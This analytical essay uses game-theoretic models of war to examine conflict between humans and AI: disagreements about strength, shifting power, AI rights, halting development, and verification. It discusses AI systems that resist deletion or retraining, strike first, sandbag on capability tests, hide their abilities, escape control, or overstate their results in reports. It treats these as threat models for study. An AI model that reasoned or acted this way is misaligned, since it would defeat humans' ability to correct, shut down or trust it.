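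In practice, people often fail to make this kind of inference. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (Serena, 2019) models parties who learn nothing from a rival's willingness to fight. It compares them to auction bidders who overpay because they do not ask why everyone else bid less.

### The defence of mutual optimism

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), replied that Fey and Ramsay had ruled out war by assumption, because their model lets a side that prefers to negotiate impose a settlement on an opponent who would rather fight. Slantchev and Tarar used the usual model, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or goes to war.

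Suppose humans make an offer to an AI that knows its own strength. A strong AI would win a war with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.4, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong AI will therefore accept a share of at least 0.7, and a weak one a share of at least 0.3. If humans offer 0.7, they keep 0.3. If they offer 0.3, they keep 0.7 when the AI is weak, but fight and expect only 0.1 when it is strong. Humans expect to do better with the smaller offer if they think the probability that the AI is strong is below two-thirds. War then occurs only if humans are optimistic enough to make the smaller offer and the AI is strong.

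This is the same risk–return trade-off, but the uncertainty is about strength instead of cost. Fey and Ramsay treat it as a separate explanation of war. Slantchev and Tarar treat it as one of several ways that mutual optimism can lead to war, alongside costly signals, but their definition of optimism is looser than the condition derived above. If humans think there is a 0.6 probability that the AI is strong, they put their own chance of winning at 0.36. A strong AI puts its chance at 0.8. The two estimates add up to 1.16, and the excess of 0.16 is less than the combined costs of 0.2, so some settlements would still satisfy both sides. But humans do better on average by making the smaller offer and risking war.

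Fey and Ramsay had already objected to models like this. Once the AI refuses, humans know that it is strong and want to raise their offer, but the model does not let them. If the two sides had a hotline, one of them would use it. Slantchev and Tarar answer that a refusal is less informative when there are more than two possible levels of strength. It shows only that the AI is not the weakest kind, and humans may still be optimistic enough to make another offer that a very strong AI would refuse.

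They also considered a model in which the side content with the status quo can always reopen talks after its opponent decides to fight. That side would never concede anything, so it could keep the existing division for ever and leave its opponent with less than its war payoff. Peace occurs in such a model whatever the two sides believe, because neither can fight without the other's consent.

That rule does not fit a conflict between humans and AI. Humans could not use a hotline to stop an AI that had decided to attack, and an AI could not keep humans talking once they had decided to shut it down. Fey and Ramsay's theorem is therefore weak evidence that the two sides would avoid war, though their point about learning from an opponent's confidence still applies.

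Baliga and Sjöström report a further result that supports Blainey. If the two sides are unsure only of each other's cost of fighting, a mediator can keep the peace by proposing to divide the stake in proportion to strength. If they are unsure of each other's strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because strong parties will settle only for large shares, and weak ones will then claim to be strong unless the claim carries some risk of war.

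### Russia and Japan in 1904

Fearon's main example of a disagreement about strength is the Russo-Japanese War. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. At the imperial council that decided on war on 4 February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If we take "almost certain" to mean 0.95, the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.45, which is 0.45 more than they would if both were correct. The two countries' combined losses from fighting would have had to reach nearly half the value of what they were disputing to leave room for a deal.

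Russia and Japan had exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria in 1903. Japan was willing to compromise. The Tsar and his advisers also wanted to avoid a war, which they thought would divert resources from more important places, but they made no real concessions because they believed Japan was too weak to dare attack.

Japan had the better information. Its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own army, which had seen little combat. But Russia would have had no reason to believe them if they had told it this, and explaining how they planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

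Fey and Ramsay's inference should have helped the Russians. A country that keeps pressing its demands against a much stronger opponent may know something its opponent doesn't. But the Russians did not expect Japan to fight, so they saw nothing in its behaviour that needed explaining. Their mistake about Japan's strength led them to misjudge its willingness to fight, which makes it hard to say which mistake caused the war.

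### Uncertainty and disagreement between humans and AI

Goldstein thinks that humans and AI would be unusually likely to misjudge each other. Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions, but nobody knows how to convert a score into a chance of winning a war. The problem may be growing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that the abilities AI systems need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Goldstein adds that humans and AI have never fought a war. They might fight over data and networks instead of territory, and chemical or biological weapons might not harm an AI. Developers do not fully understand how their systems reach decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations. The systems may also act far faster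 than people can.

Most of these factors make the outcome hard to predict, but they don't by themselves make the two sides disagree about it. Suppose humans and an AI both think the AI's chance of winning could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, with an average of 0.5. If they care only about their average result, the bargaining range is as wide as it would be if both knew the chance was exactly 0.5. Goldstein raises this objection himself, and it applies to the lack of past wars, the unfamiliar weapons and the difference in speed. Weak measurement and opaque systems can cause disagreement, but only if the AI knows something about itself that its testers don't. An AI may understand its own workings no better than its developers do.

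A lack of evidence can still matter indirectly. Two states that have fought before share a record that should bring their estimates closer together. Without such a record, each side has to rely more on its prior assumptions, and Harsanyi's argument works only if both sides have the same ones. Goldstein suggests that humans and AI might analyse data in quite different ways. If so, they could reach different estimates from the same evidence, even without secrets, and Fey and Ramsay's theorem would not rule out war.

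But different ways of reasoning could just as easily lead each side to overrate the other, which would widen the bargaining range. We should expect mutual optimism only if something makes at least one side err in its own favour. Apart from deliberate deception, only one item on Goldstein's list would do this. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents, and some may keep assuming that such systems will always be docile. Goldstein says that these people in effect put humanity's chance of victory at 1. With the costs in the example above, there would then be no bargaining range if the AI put its own chance above 0.3, even if the AI was right.

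People who see AI as a tool might never try to negotiate a settlement with it. They would also miss the warning that Fey and Ramsay's argument relies on. If an AI refused to back down, they might see a malfunction to fix instead of evidence that it expected to win.

### How well AI models judge their own abilities

An AI might overrate itself too. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident on average, although more capable Claude models were less so.

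In another experiment, the researchers offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. The models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out, but all of them kept predicting success more than half the time. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to accept fewer contracts and made more money. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. Mutual-optimism explanations of war likewise assume that each side chooses rationally but overestimates its chances.

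Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found larger errors on longer tasks. They had three models attempt 100 difficult software problems, then asked a second copy of each model to review the finished work and estimate the chance it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
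| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If an AI made an error of this size about a war, the example above would have no settlement that both sides preferred to fighting, even if humans judged their own chances perfectly. A second opinion from another model might not help. Before starting work, the three models all made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 per cent of the problems, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

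Asking the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad work almost equally, so it became more cautious without getting better at telling them apart.

These models are now well behind the best available, but newer ones also exaggerate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

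None of this is strong evidence of how an AI would estimate its chances in a war. Software problems don't involve an opponent, and a model may exaggerate in a report because its training rewarded impressive reports, regardless of what it would bet on. Exaggeration could even make peace more likely, because humans who believed it would lower their estimate of their own chances and offer the AI more.

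Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge currently limits the danger from misaligned AI, because an AI that cannot tell which actions will fail is more likely to get caught. They warn that this could change quickly. An AI with better self-knowledge would be less likely to start a war it would lose, but also better at recognising one it could win.

### Human surprise at what AI can do

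Humans have recently underestimated AI in at least one area that would matter in a war. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take human experts 20 hours.

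AISI then built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

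The result shows that specialists who measure such abilities can misjudge how far they will advance within months. It does not show that these models could defeat a prepared opponent, because AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse and nobody was defending the network. Politicians and generals, who follow the evidence less closely, may be further behind. But the institute found its mistake by running the test, and then published the result. Such errors last only until the next good measurement, unless the AI hides what it can do. Experts can also overestimate what AI can do, and people who took AI companies' talk of automated researchers at face value would have expected more than 15 per cent in Epoch AI's experiment.

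### If only humans are wrong

Most of the error in mutual optimism could be on the human side, because an AI might judge humans quite accurately. Models learn from an enormous record of human behaviour, including histories of wars and descriptions of how governments and armies work. Humans have no comparable record of AI systems with goals of their own. Goldstein cites 2024 research by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 did better than people on most tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. However, such tests are much easier than predicting how a government would act in a war, and an AI that understood humans well could still misjudge itself, as the coding experiments suggest.

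This would not guarantee a settlement. If the AI's estimate is correct, the two estimates sum to more than one by the size of the human error, and a large enough error can eliminate the bargaining range by itself. In the original example, if the AI's estimate of 0.6 were right, humans would have a 0.4 chance of winning but believe they had a 0.9 chance.

In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), Fey and Ramsay dropped the assumption that war needs both sides to stand firm, and let either side start one. They found that mutual optimism is never necessary for war. There is some risk of war if even one side could be optimistic.

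One of their examples involves a new weapon. Each country is equally likely to be able to attack with it, only defend against it, or do neither. A country that can attack has a 90 per cent chance of beating one with neither ability, but only a 30 per cent chance against one that can only defend. All other fights are even. Peace gives each side half of the stake, and war has a small cost. Countries that can attack and countries that can only defend both start with an average chance of winning of about 57 per cent, so both are optimistic. But in equilibrium only those that can attack start wars. A country that can only defend has an advantage only over attackers, who will fight it anyway, and it would gain nothing by starting an even fight with anyone else. So two defenders stay at peace even though both are optimistic, while an attacker goes to war with a country that has neither ability,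 even though that country knows it would probably lose.

An AI that judged the odds accurately might try to correct humans' mistaken estimate by showing what it could do. It would then face the same problem as Japan in 1904. Humans might not believe a claim alone, and a convincing demonstration could reveal the weaknesses the AI was counting on and give humans time to fix them.

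## Promises that cannot be trusted when power is shifting

An AI that convinced humans of its true strength might still end up at war with them. If they learned that it was weak today but would soon be strong, they would have a reason to fight while they could still win. The two sides would have a commitment problem, because the AI would later gain by breaking any deal that both now prefer to war. They would have this problem even though neither was hiding anything or making a mistake. Political scientists call a war preventive when one side starts it because it expects to be weaker later.

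### A war with nothing left to find out

Suppose humans and an AI have a prize of size 1 to divide today and another of size 1 to divide later. Humans would win a war today with probability 0.8. The AI then grows stronger, so humans would win a later war with probability 0.2. The winner of a war today gets both prizes, while the winner of a later war gets only the second. Fighting either war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Both sides know all of this.

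1. If humans fight today, they expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. The AI expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3.
2. If there is peace today, the AI could later expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war, so it will accept no less than 0.7 of the second prize. That leaves humans at most 0.3.
3. The most the AI can offer today is the whole of the first prize, which is worth 1.
4. Humans therefore get at most 1.3 from peace. They expect 1.5 from war, so they fight.

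The war wastes 0.2. If the two sides instead split each prize 0.8 to 0.2, humans would get 1.6 and the AI 0.4, which is 0.1 more for each than they expect from fighting. But when the second prize came up, the AI would be entitled to 0.2 under the deal and could expect 0.7 from a war. It would demand new terms, and humans would have to give in. Humans can foresee this, so they can't rely on the AI's promise today, even if the AI means it. The AI loses too, because it expects only 0.3 from fighting and would have got 0.4 if it could have made a promise it couldn't break.

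The total of 1.3 assumes the best case for humans, in which the AI later takes only the least it would accept. If the AI instead left humans with only their war payoff, they would get 0.1 of the second prize, for a total of 1.1.

No one in this example expects the AI to attack. Fearon stressed that a declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Humans might therefore prefer to fight now even if the AI truthfully told them that it hopes never to fight them.

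### How far and how fast power moves

Humans fight when they would lose more by waiting than the AI can make up for today. In the example, waiting lowers their chance of winning the second prize from 0.8 to 0.2, a loss of 0.6. The AI can give them the 0.2 of the first prize that they would not expect to win in a war, and peace avoids another 0.2 in losses from fighting. Together these make up for only 0.4 of the 0.6, so humans fight. If their chance fell only to 0.5, they would lose 0.3 by waiting, and the AI could offer them enough to prevent war.

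The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the same total of 2 arrives in seven equal instalments, and humans' chance of winning still falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but by 0.1 between each instalment and the next. A war at any point settles all the remaining instalments. The AI can now compensate humans for each small loss before the next one comes. Humans can get as much as 1.53 from peace, which is just enough to keep them from fighting.

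Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war besides preventive war, including pre-emptive attacks. If two sides dispute a prize of size 1, whichever strikes first wins with probability 0.7, and war costs each side 0.1, then both expect 0.6 from striking first. No division of the prize gives both of them that much. If a side holds its fire, its chance of winning may suddenly drop from 0.7 to 0.3, which is why Fearon's gunslingers cannot leave each other alone.

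Sides can also fight over something that would make its owner stronger. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights, high ground that would give a decisive military advantage to whoever held it. He expects similar disputes between humans and AI over whether an AI may improve itself and whether humans may keep an off-switch. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, while one that wins even a limited right to improve itself becomes stronger. Compromising does not avoid the problem, because a smaller concession still shifts some power.

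Powell described a separate mechanism that does not require power to shift. If keeping the peace means spending heavily every year to deter an opponent, a side may decide that a war to remove the threat would be cheaper. Humans might reason this way if they had to guard every important computer network against an AI indefinitely.

Powell thought political scientists had relied too much on private information to explain war. Private information explains long wars poorly, since after years of fighting each side should know how strong the other is. A commitment problem can persist however much the two sides learn, because knowing an opponent's strength does not make its promises more reliable.

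The political scientist Kai Quek compared the two explanations in laboratory experiments where participants bargained for money. Conflict was much more frequent when they faced a commitment problem. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. The participants risked only a few dollars, but the theory depends on the relative size of the payoffs, not their absolute size. The experiments support the claim that people respond to commitment problems much as the models predict. They do not show how often such problems arise outside the laboratory, or whether an AI would respond in the same way.

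### Why AI might gain power suddenly

Goldstein expects the balance of power between humans and AI to shift further and faster than it usually does between states. Part of his case rests on scaling laws, the finding that a language model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Companies profit from better models, so they will probably keep paying for larger ones. AI systems may also help build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster, a process called recursive self-improvement.

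Abilities may also appear abruptly. Goldstein cites 2022 research by Wei and colleagues in which models failed almost completely at some tasks until they reached a certain scale, then improved sharply. Those models are now very old, and the tasks had little to do with war. The sudden success of OpenAI's models on AISI's hardest network test is a better example. The evidence for runaway self-improvement is weaker, because models fell far short of human researchers in Epoch AI's experiment.

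The bargaining model depends on each side's chance of winning a war, and an AI's chance need not rise with its test scores. An AI could become much better at mathematics without becoming more dangerous to an army. It could also gain much more power overnight, with no new abilities, if a government put it in charge of weapons or a power grid. Humans control that kind of shift more directly than they control scientific progress.

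Sudden shifts in power have preceded several wars between states. Goldstein cites a list of such shifts from the political scientist Jack Levy, including Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904, which made it easier to send troops east. Japan's odds were unlikely to improve after that, which may have given it another reason to attack that year, besides the two countries' disagreement about their strength. Levy also argued that leaders see a fast shift as a sign that their rival will end up far ahead, and that it leaves them less time to find allies or reach an agreement.

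Some rising powers provoke no war. According to research Goldstein cites, the motive to attack is much weaker if the rising side is unlikely to overtake its rival. A rising side that is content with existing arrangements also has less reason to renegotiate them. Humans would find it hard to rely on either point when dealing with an AI whose eventual strength nobody can predict and whose goals they do not know.

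### Halting the transition

Humans who fear a stronger AI might be able to stop developing it without a war. Mohseni studies this choice in a model with two periods. In the first, humans and an AI reach an agreement. Humans can then keep that agreement by halting the AI's development, or let the AI become more capable and less dependent on them and bargain again. They halt if they expect the second agreement to be worse for them than the first. Halting is more likely the more independent the AI would become, the more it could harm humans if talks failed, and the harder it could bargain.

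Halting can be wasteful, and the waste comes entirely from the AI's inability to commit to a later division. In an invented example, the first agreement is worth 6 to humans and 4 to the AI. Continuing would produce 30 in total, but the AI would by then be strong enough to keep 25 and leave humans 5. Humans would halt, since 6 is more than 5, even though both sides would be better off continuing if humans got 10 and the AI got 20. Mohseni proves that if the AI could commit in the first period to a later division, humans would halt only when no later division would leave one side better off than halting and the other no worse off.

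An AI that cared enough about humans would also solve the problem, since it would choose to leave them a good share. Otherwise someone has to build a device that holds the AI to its promise, even if the AI later becomes able to outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni recommends building such devices while humans can still call a halt. The two sides would have to bargain over the device's terms too, and those terms would get worse for humans the longer they waited.

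In Mohseni's model, humans can always halt the AI successfully, and they give up only the benefit of a more capable one. In the two-period example, they have to fight and have a one-in-five chance of losing. Real attempts to stop an AI could fall anywhere between these cases. Halting an AI that cannot resist is an ordinary business or policy decision, but halting one that can resist may start a war. A government that postpones the decision to learn more may therefore also be making it more dangerous.

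### Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs rights

Humans could try to make cooperation more valuable to an AI than anything it could take by force. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could do this. They begin with current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. If the AI's goals only partly match the company's, the company has good reason to delete or retrain it, because a better-matched replacement is worth more. The company gets the benefit, but if the AI resists, much of the danger falls on everyone else.

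AI in general may be growing stronger, but a particular system may expect its developer to replace it within months. If the replacement has different goals, the older system gains nothing by waiting. Humans and that system could then each see themselves as the declining side.

Salib and Goldstein model human–AI conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side chooses to attack or ignore the other. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, this includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. Ignoring means pursuing one's own goals and leaving the other side alone.

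| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Humans should therefore attack in both cases, and so should the AI, which leaves each side with 1,000. The game has the same structure as the pre-emptive war described above. Peace produces 6,000 in total, and no division of 6,000 gives both sides more than the 5,000 each could get from a surprise attack.

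Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects deletion. Salib and Goldstein test a right not to be deleted with a version of the game in which humans keep control of the AI's work but treat it less harshly. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans keep 3,500. But this result depends on the exact numbers. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so no split would satisfy both. The right also takes something from humans and gives it to the AI, so the AI would expect humans to withdraw it when keeping it meant giving up too much.

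Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Property rights would let it keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from extracting better terms by threatening to destroy it. A contract between the two sides not to attack each other would be useless, because no court could enforce it against the winner of a war. But courts could enforce small exchanges, each of which would leave both sides better off.

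In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. If both expect trade to continue for long enough, both prefer it to war. They might still fight, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here too, by showing the AI that humans intended to cooperate.

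In the calculation, a distant trade is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that if the two sides cared less about later gains, they would generally just need more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than a surprise attack. The effect is the same if each trade has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last. Trading very quickly would reduce this problem, since thousands of exchanges could happen before either side grew impatient. It would not help if the AI were about to become strong enough to do without humans.

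### When an AI has no more use for trade

Mohseni makes this objection, arguing that rights to trade support peace only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the arrangement. The AI gains less from trade as it depends less on humans. Laws can also protect humans by making conflict damaging to the AI, but the losses have to remain large compared with what the AI can produce.

In Mohseni's model, such an AI would concede only a limited amount. Suppose it would lose a tenth of its possible output if humans stopped cooperating, and humans could destroy another tenth in a conflict. An AI that did not care about humans would then leave them at most a fifth of all resources. If they needed three-tenths to be as well off as they were before AI, no system of rights would get it for them. Another powerful AI might enforce the law on their behalf, but they would then have to trust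 that AI.

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI that could win while losing almost nothing, and that had nothing to gain from human work, would have no reason to respect the arrangement. They expect that point to come late, because an AI that is better than humans at everything may still gain by leaving some tasks to them and spending its own time on more valuable ones. Mohseni replies that what humans add must also be worth more to the AI than the resources they need.

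Rights could even make the outcome worse. An AI might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to become stronger, and attack once it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein answer that war is almost certain without rights, so granting them can hardly make it more likely, though they concede that a war delayed by rights could be far more destructive. Their answer relies on treating the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, and they acknowledge that other games might describe it better. For example, if the payoff from a surprise attack were 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent. Peace could then last without rights, and giving an AI the means to grow stronger would be dangerous.

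They therefore exclude some rights. An AI would have no right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private, because each of these could shift power or hide a shift from humans. They also suggest giving an AI its other rights only if it does not buy weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation would help the AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet caused harm.

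### What humans can promise an AI

Humans would also find it hard to make credible promises. They may need an AI to give up its advantage first, for example by admitting that its goals differ from the ones its developers wanted, or by showing them how it could escape. Once it has done this, they no longer need to give it the promised reward. Salib and Goldstein add that if humans expect the AI to become more powerful, they have a further reason to break their word while they can.

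Some AI safety researchers want developers to compensate AIs that cooperate. A developer could offer computing power, money for a purpose the AI favours, or a commitment to store the AI's trained parameters so that someone could run it again later. The offer works only if the AI believes it. Suppose the AI expects 0.3 from resisting, and the developer offers 0.4 for cooperation. The AI should accept only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the developer will keep its promise. If the developer offers 0.6, the AI needs to be only 50 per cent sure, but the developer will be more tempted to break the promise.

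A weak AI needs much less trust to accept an offer. If it expects only 0.02 from resisting, an offer of 0.1 is attractive if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the developer will keep its promise. The same offer would not tempt an AI that expected to win. Developers can therefore make small but useful offers to systems that would probably fail if they rebelled, and they would learn about misaligned goals before stronger systems had them.

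Developers could make their promises more believable by paying part of the reward in advance or by giving the money to an independent trustee. The right to sue that Salib and Goldstein propose would let the AI claim what it was owed. But advance payment gives the AI resources it could use against humans, so it works best when the reward brings little power.

Reputation might also help, though it could not help Fearon's gunslingers. Developers deal with one AI model after another, and later models can read about how people treated earlier ones. A developer that broke its promise to one model would find it harder to bargain with the next. But the developer also chooses what its models read in training, so a capable model would know that its picture of the developer's record might be false. Researchers also routinely deceive models in tests, which gives models more reason to doubt that record.

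### Keeping a war limited

Two sides that go to war often still limit how destructive it becomes. Goldstein describes this as another agreement that they must reach without trust. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side therefore prefers restraint if it thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too.

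This differs from the two-period example, because a side that trusts its opponent to show restraint does not want to break the agreement. The difficulty is working out what the agreement is. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies solve this problem with focal points, stopping places that both recognise without discussion. A coastline, unlike a line drawn across an open plain, is a clear place to stop an advance. The rule against using nuclear weapons works because everyone can tell whether someone has broken it.

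Goldstein thinks many of these focal points would be missing between humans and AI. They often rely on symmetry. One side spares the other's cities partly because it has cities of its own to protect, but an AI may have no cities or civilians. Its data centres may be in human cities, so humans might be unable to attack it without killing their own people. An AI might see no special reason to avoid biological weapons, since they could not harm it. Distance usually weakens an attacking army, but it might not protect humans from an AI that operated over the internet.

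He suggests creating the symmetries deliberately. Developers could keep military AI systems clearly separate from civilian ones, or governments could give AI its own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that nuclear powers publish price lists for acts of destruction. Humans could announce in advance which computing cluster they would destroy if AI attacked a particular city.

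Humans and AIs may share more focal points than Goldstein suggests. Language models learn from human writing, including which limits people have respected in war. But this knowledge doesn't ensure restraint, and the models in Payne's simulated crises often escalated to the nuclear level. An AI would also want to protect things such as its power supply and the stored copies of its parameters, which could serve as hostages much as cities do.

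A lack of focal points would make a war worse but might make it less likely. In the two-period example, suppose both sides expect any war to become total, lowering each side's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1. Humans then expect 1.3 from fighting today. The AI would expect only 0.5 from fighting later, so peace could give humans as much as 1.5, and they no longer need to fight. Goldstein's proposals for limiting a war could therefore make war more likely by reducing the fear of it.

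### Limits on capability

If shifting power causes the problem, humans could try to limit the shift. Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. The two-period example suggests that the limit need not stop progress. Suppose a limit keeps humans' later chance of winning at 0.6 instead of 0.2, so the two sides divide the second prize 0.6 to 0.4. If the AI concedes 0.95 of the first prize, humans get 1.55 in total and the AI gets 0.45. Both do better than in a war today. An AI in this position should welcome a limit on its own growth, because without one humans would attack it.

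AI companies could also agree on a series of limits, each of which a company could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. This would split one large shift in power into smaller ones with a chance to stop between them, much like the example with seven instalments.

Companies would need a way to tell when a system had reached a limit. One possible measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. But reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks, can make a model much better at acting in the world without improving its text prediction. Companies could therefore build more capable models within a perplexity limit by relying more on reinforcement learning.

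Goldstein also worries that dangerous abilities may jump suddenly even while text prediction improves steadily, as the scaling laws Goldstein cites describe. A company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models' chance of defeating humans rose sharply. Tests of specific abilities, such as breaking into networks, would track the danger more closely, but an AI has more reason to fail those tests deliberately.

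A limit also requires promises between companies. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but still gain by secretly going faster than the others. Unless they can detect cheating and respond before the cheater gets far ahead, they face a commitment problem of their own.

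## Whether interpretability and verification could prevent conflict

An agreement to limit AI works only if someone can detect cheating. Better ways of checking could remove other causes of war too. Two sides that disagree about who would win could run tests until they agreed, and an AI that distrusted a human promise might accept it after confirming that humans meant to keep it. What someone has to check depends on the cause:

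| Cause of war | What someone would have to verify | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about strength | The AI's abilities and the quality of human defences | Both sides |
| Uncertainty about resolve | How far the AI would go to resist, and how much humans would give up to stop it | Both sides |
| Distrust of the AI's promises | The AI's goals, and whether they would stay the same as it grew stronger | Humans |
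| Distrust of humans' promises | Whether humans intend to keep their word and will still be able to | The AI |

Even on the human side, most of the evidence about an AI comes from the company that built it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses, for METR, what Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote about the risk from its own systems. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future, but a government that relied on this review would still largely be trusting Anthropic's account of itself.

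### When silence gives a party away

In Fearon's account of war, the two sides cannot settle their differences by talking because either might lie about its strength. If they could prove their strength, they might be unable to keep it secret, because each would take the other's refusal to offer proof as a sign of weakness. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out this reasoning in 1981.

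Suppose an AI's chance of beating humans is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, each equally likely, and only the AI knows which. It can prove the figure or stay silent. Humans offer it a share of what is in dispute equal to the chance they think it has.

1. If every AI stayed silent, humans would offer the average, 0.5. An AI with a chance of 0.8 would rather prove it and get 0.8.
2. Humans then know that a silent AI has a chance of 0.6 at most, so they offer silent AIs 0.4. An AI with a chance of 0.6 now does better by proving it.
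3. That leaves an average of 0.3, so an AI with a chance of 0.4 proves it too.
4. Only an AI with a chance of 0.2 has nothing to gain from proof, and its silence gives it away.

Economists call this process unraveling. Nobody forces the AI to reveal anything, but humans end up knowing its strength in every case.

Unraveling can fail if proving strength takes too many resources, or if an AI might stay silent for reasons other than weakness. Suppose half of all AIs at each level of strength cannot prove their strength. A silent AI might then be strong but unable to prove it, so humans offer silent AIs about 0.43. An AI with a 0.4 chance of winning now prefers to stay silent even if it could prove its strength. An AI with a 0.8 chance of winning and no proof also gets an offer of 0.43. If war would reduce its payoff by 0.1, it expects 0.7 from fighting, so it fights.

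The unraveling argument also works differently when an AI wants to look weak. If humans would shut down any AI they knew to be dangerous, weak AIs would want to prove they were weak, and humans would read silence as a sign of strength. But weakness is much harder to prove than strength. An AI can show that it is able to break into a network by doing so, but an AI that fails may not have tried, so unraveling does not prevent sandbagging.

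A party may also withhold proof because it would reveal something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt Slantchev and Tarar's model to show this. Two countries dispute territory, and only the second knows whether its army is weak or strong. This army also has a weak point in one of two places. The first country would gain from a sneak attack on the weak point but lose more from attacking the wrong place, so it does not attack while it has to guess. Inspectors assessing the army's strength would also find the weak point.

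Suppose the second country has a strong army and expects 0.7 from war. If it admits inspectors, the first country will offer it 0.7, the least it would accept, and then attack the weak point, so the second country does better by keeping the inspectors out. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer and the two go to war, even though the second country could have proved its strength at any time.

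### Disclosure with conditions

The second country would have no reason to keep inspectors out if the first could bind itself not to use what they found. DiGiovanni and Clifton study parties that can make this kind of bargain. Each party chooses a commitment device, in effect a set of instructions that the party cannot later override and that the other party's device can read. The instructions are to reveal private information and carry out the agreement if the other device has matching instructions, and otherwise to reveal nothing and punish the other party.

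They prove a folk theorem, game theorists' name for a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. Here, a feasible outcome occurs in some equilibrium if and only if it gives each party at least as much, on average, as that party could secure while the others did their best to punish it. These outcomes include efficient settlements, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the example, the strong country can reveal its strength, receive a suitable share and keep its weak point safe.

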